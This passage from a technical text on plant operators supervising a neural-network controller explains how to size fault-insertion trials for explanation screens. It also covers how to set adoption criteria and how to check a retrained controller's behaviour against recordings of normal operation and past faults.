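Such a trial needs more faults than one might expect. If operators correct a share p1 of faults in time with the normal screen and p2 with the explanations, the number of faults needed on each screen is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. An improvement from 60 to 90 per cent would take about 29 faults per screen, but one from 60 to 75 per cent would take about 149. With 20 operators, that is seven or eight faults each on each screen. The formula treats every fault as independent, which is only roughly true when one person handles several.

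So many faults would also keep operators more alert than they would be during months of quiet running in a real plant. A plant could spread the sessions over several weeks, mix the faults into routine simulator training, or pool results with other plants that use the same controller. A small plant may still be able to detect only large benefits. Even if operators catch all 30 faults in a trial, the true rate of missed faults could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent.

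Before the trial, the plant should decide what result would justify adding the explanations. It might require that operators correct more faults in time, with at most a small rise in needless overrides. If the explanations make no difference, the normal screen is probably better because it gives the operator less to read. The plant can then run a period in which the controller only recommends settings, like the one at Yokkaichi, to measure how often operators open each layer and whether they reject good advice in ordinary work.

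Retraining can make the results out of date. The new controller may take the usual actions in most conditions but rely on a different sensor, so a familiar explanation now leads operators to the wrong conclusion. The size of the change in the network's weights is a poor guide to whether this has happened, as the flight controller showed. Engineers should instead replay recordings of normal operation and past faults through both versions and compare their actions, highest-ranked signals and forecasts. If any of these differ, the operators need to know before the new version takes over, and engineers should repeat the trials with inserted faults.
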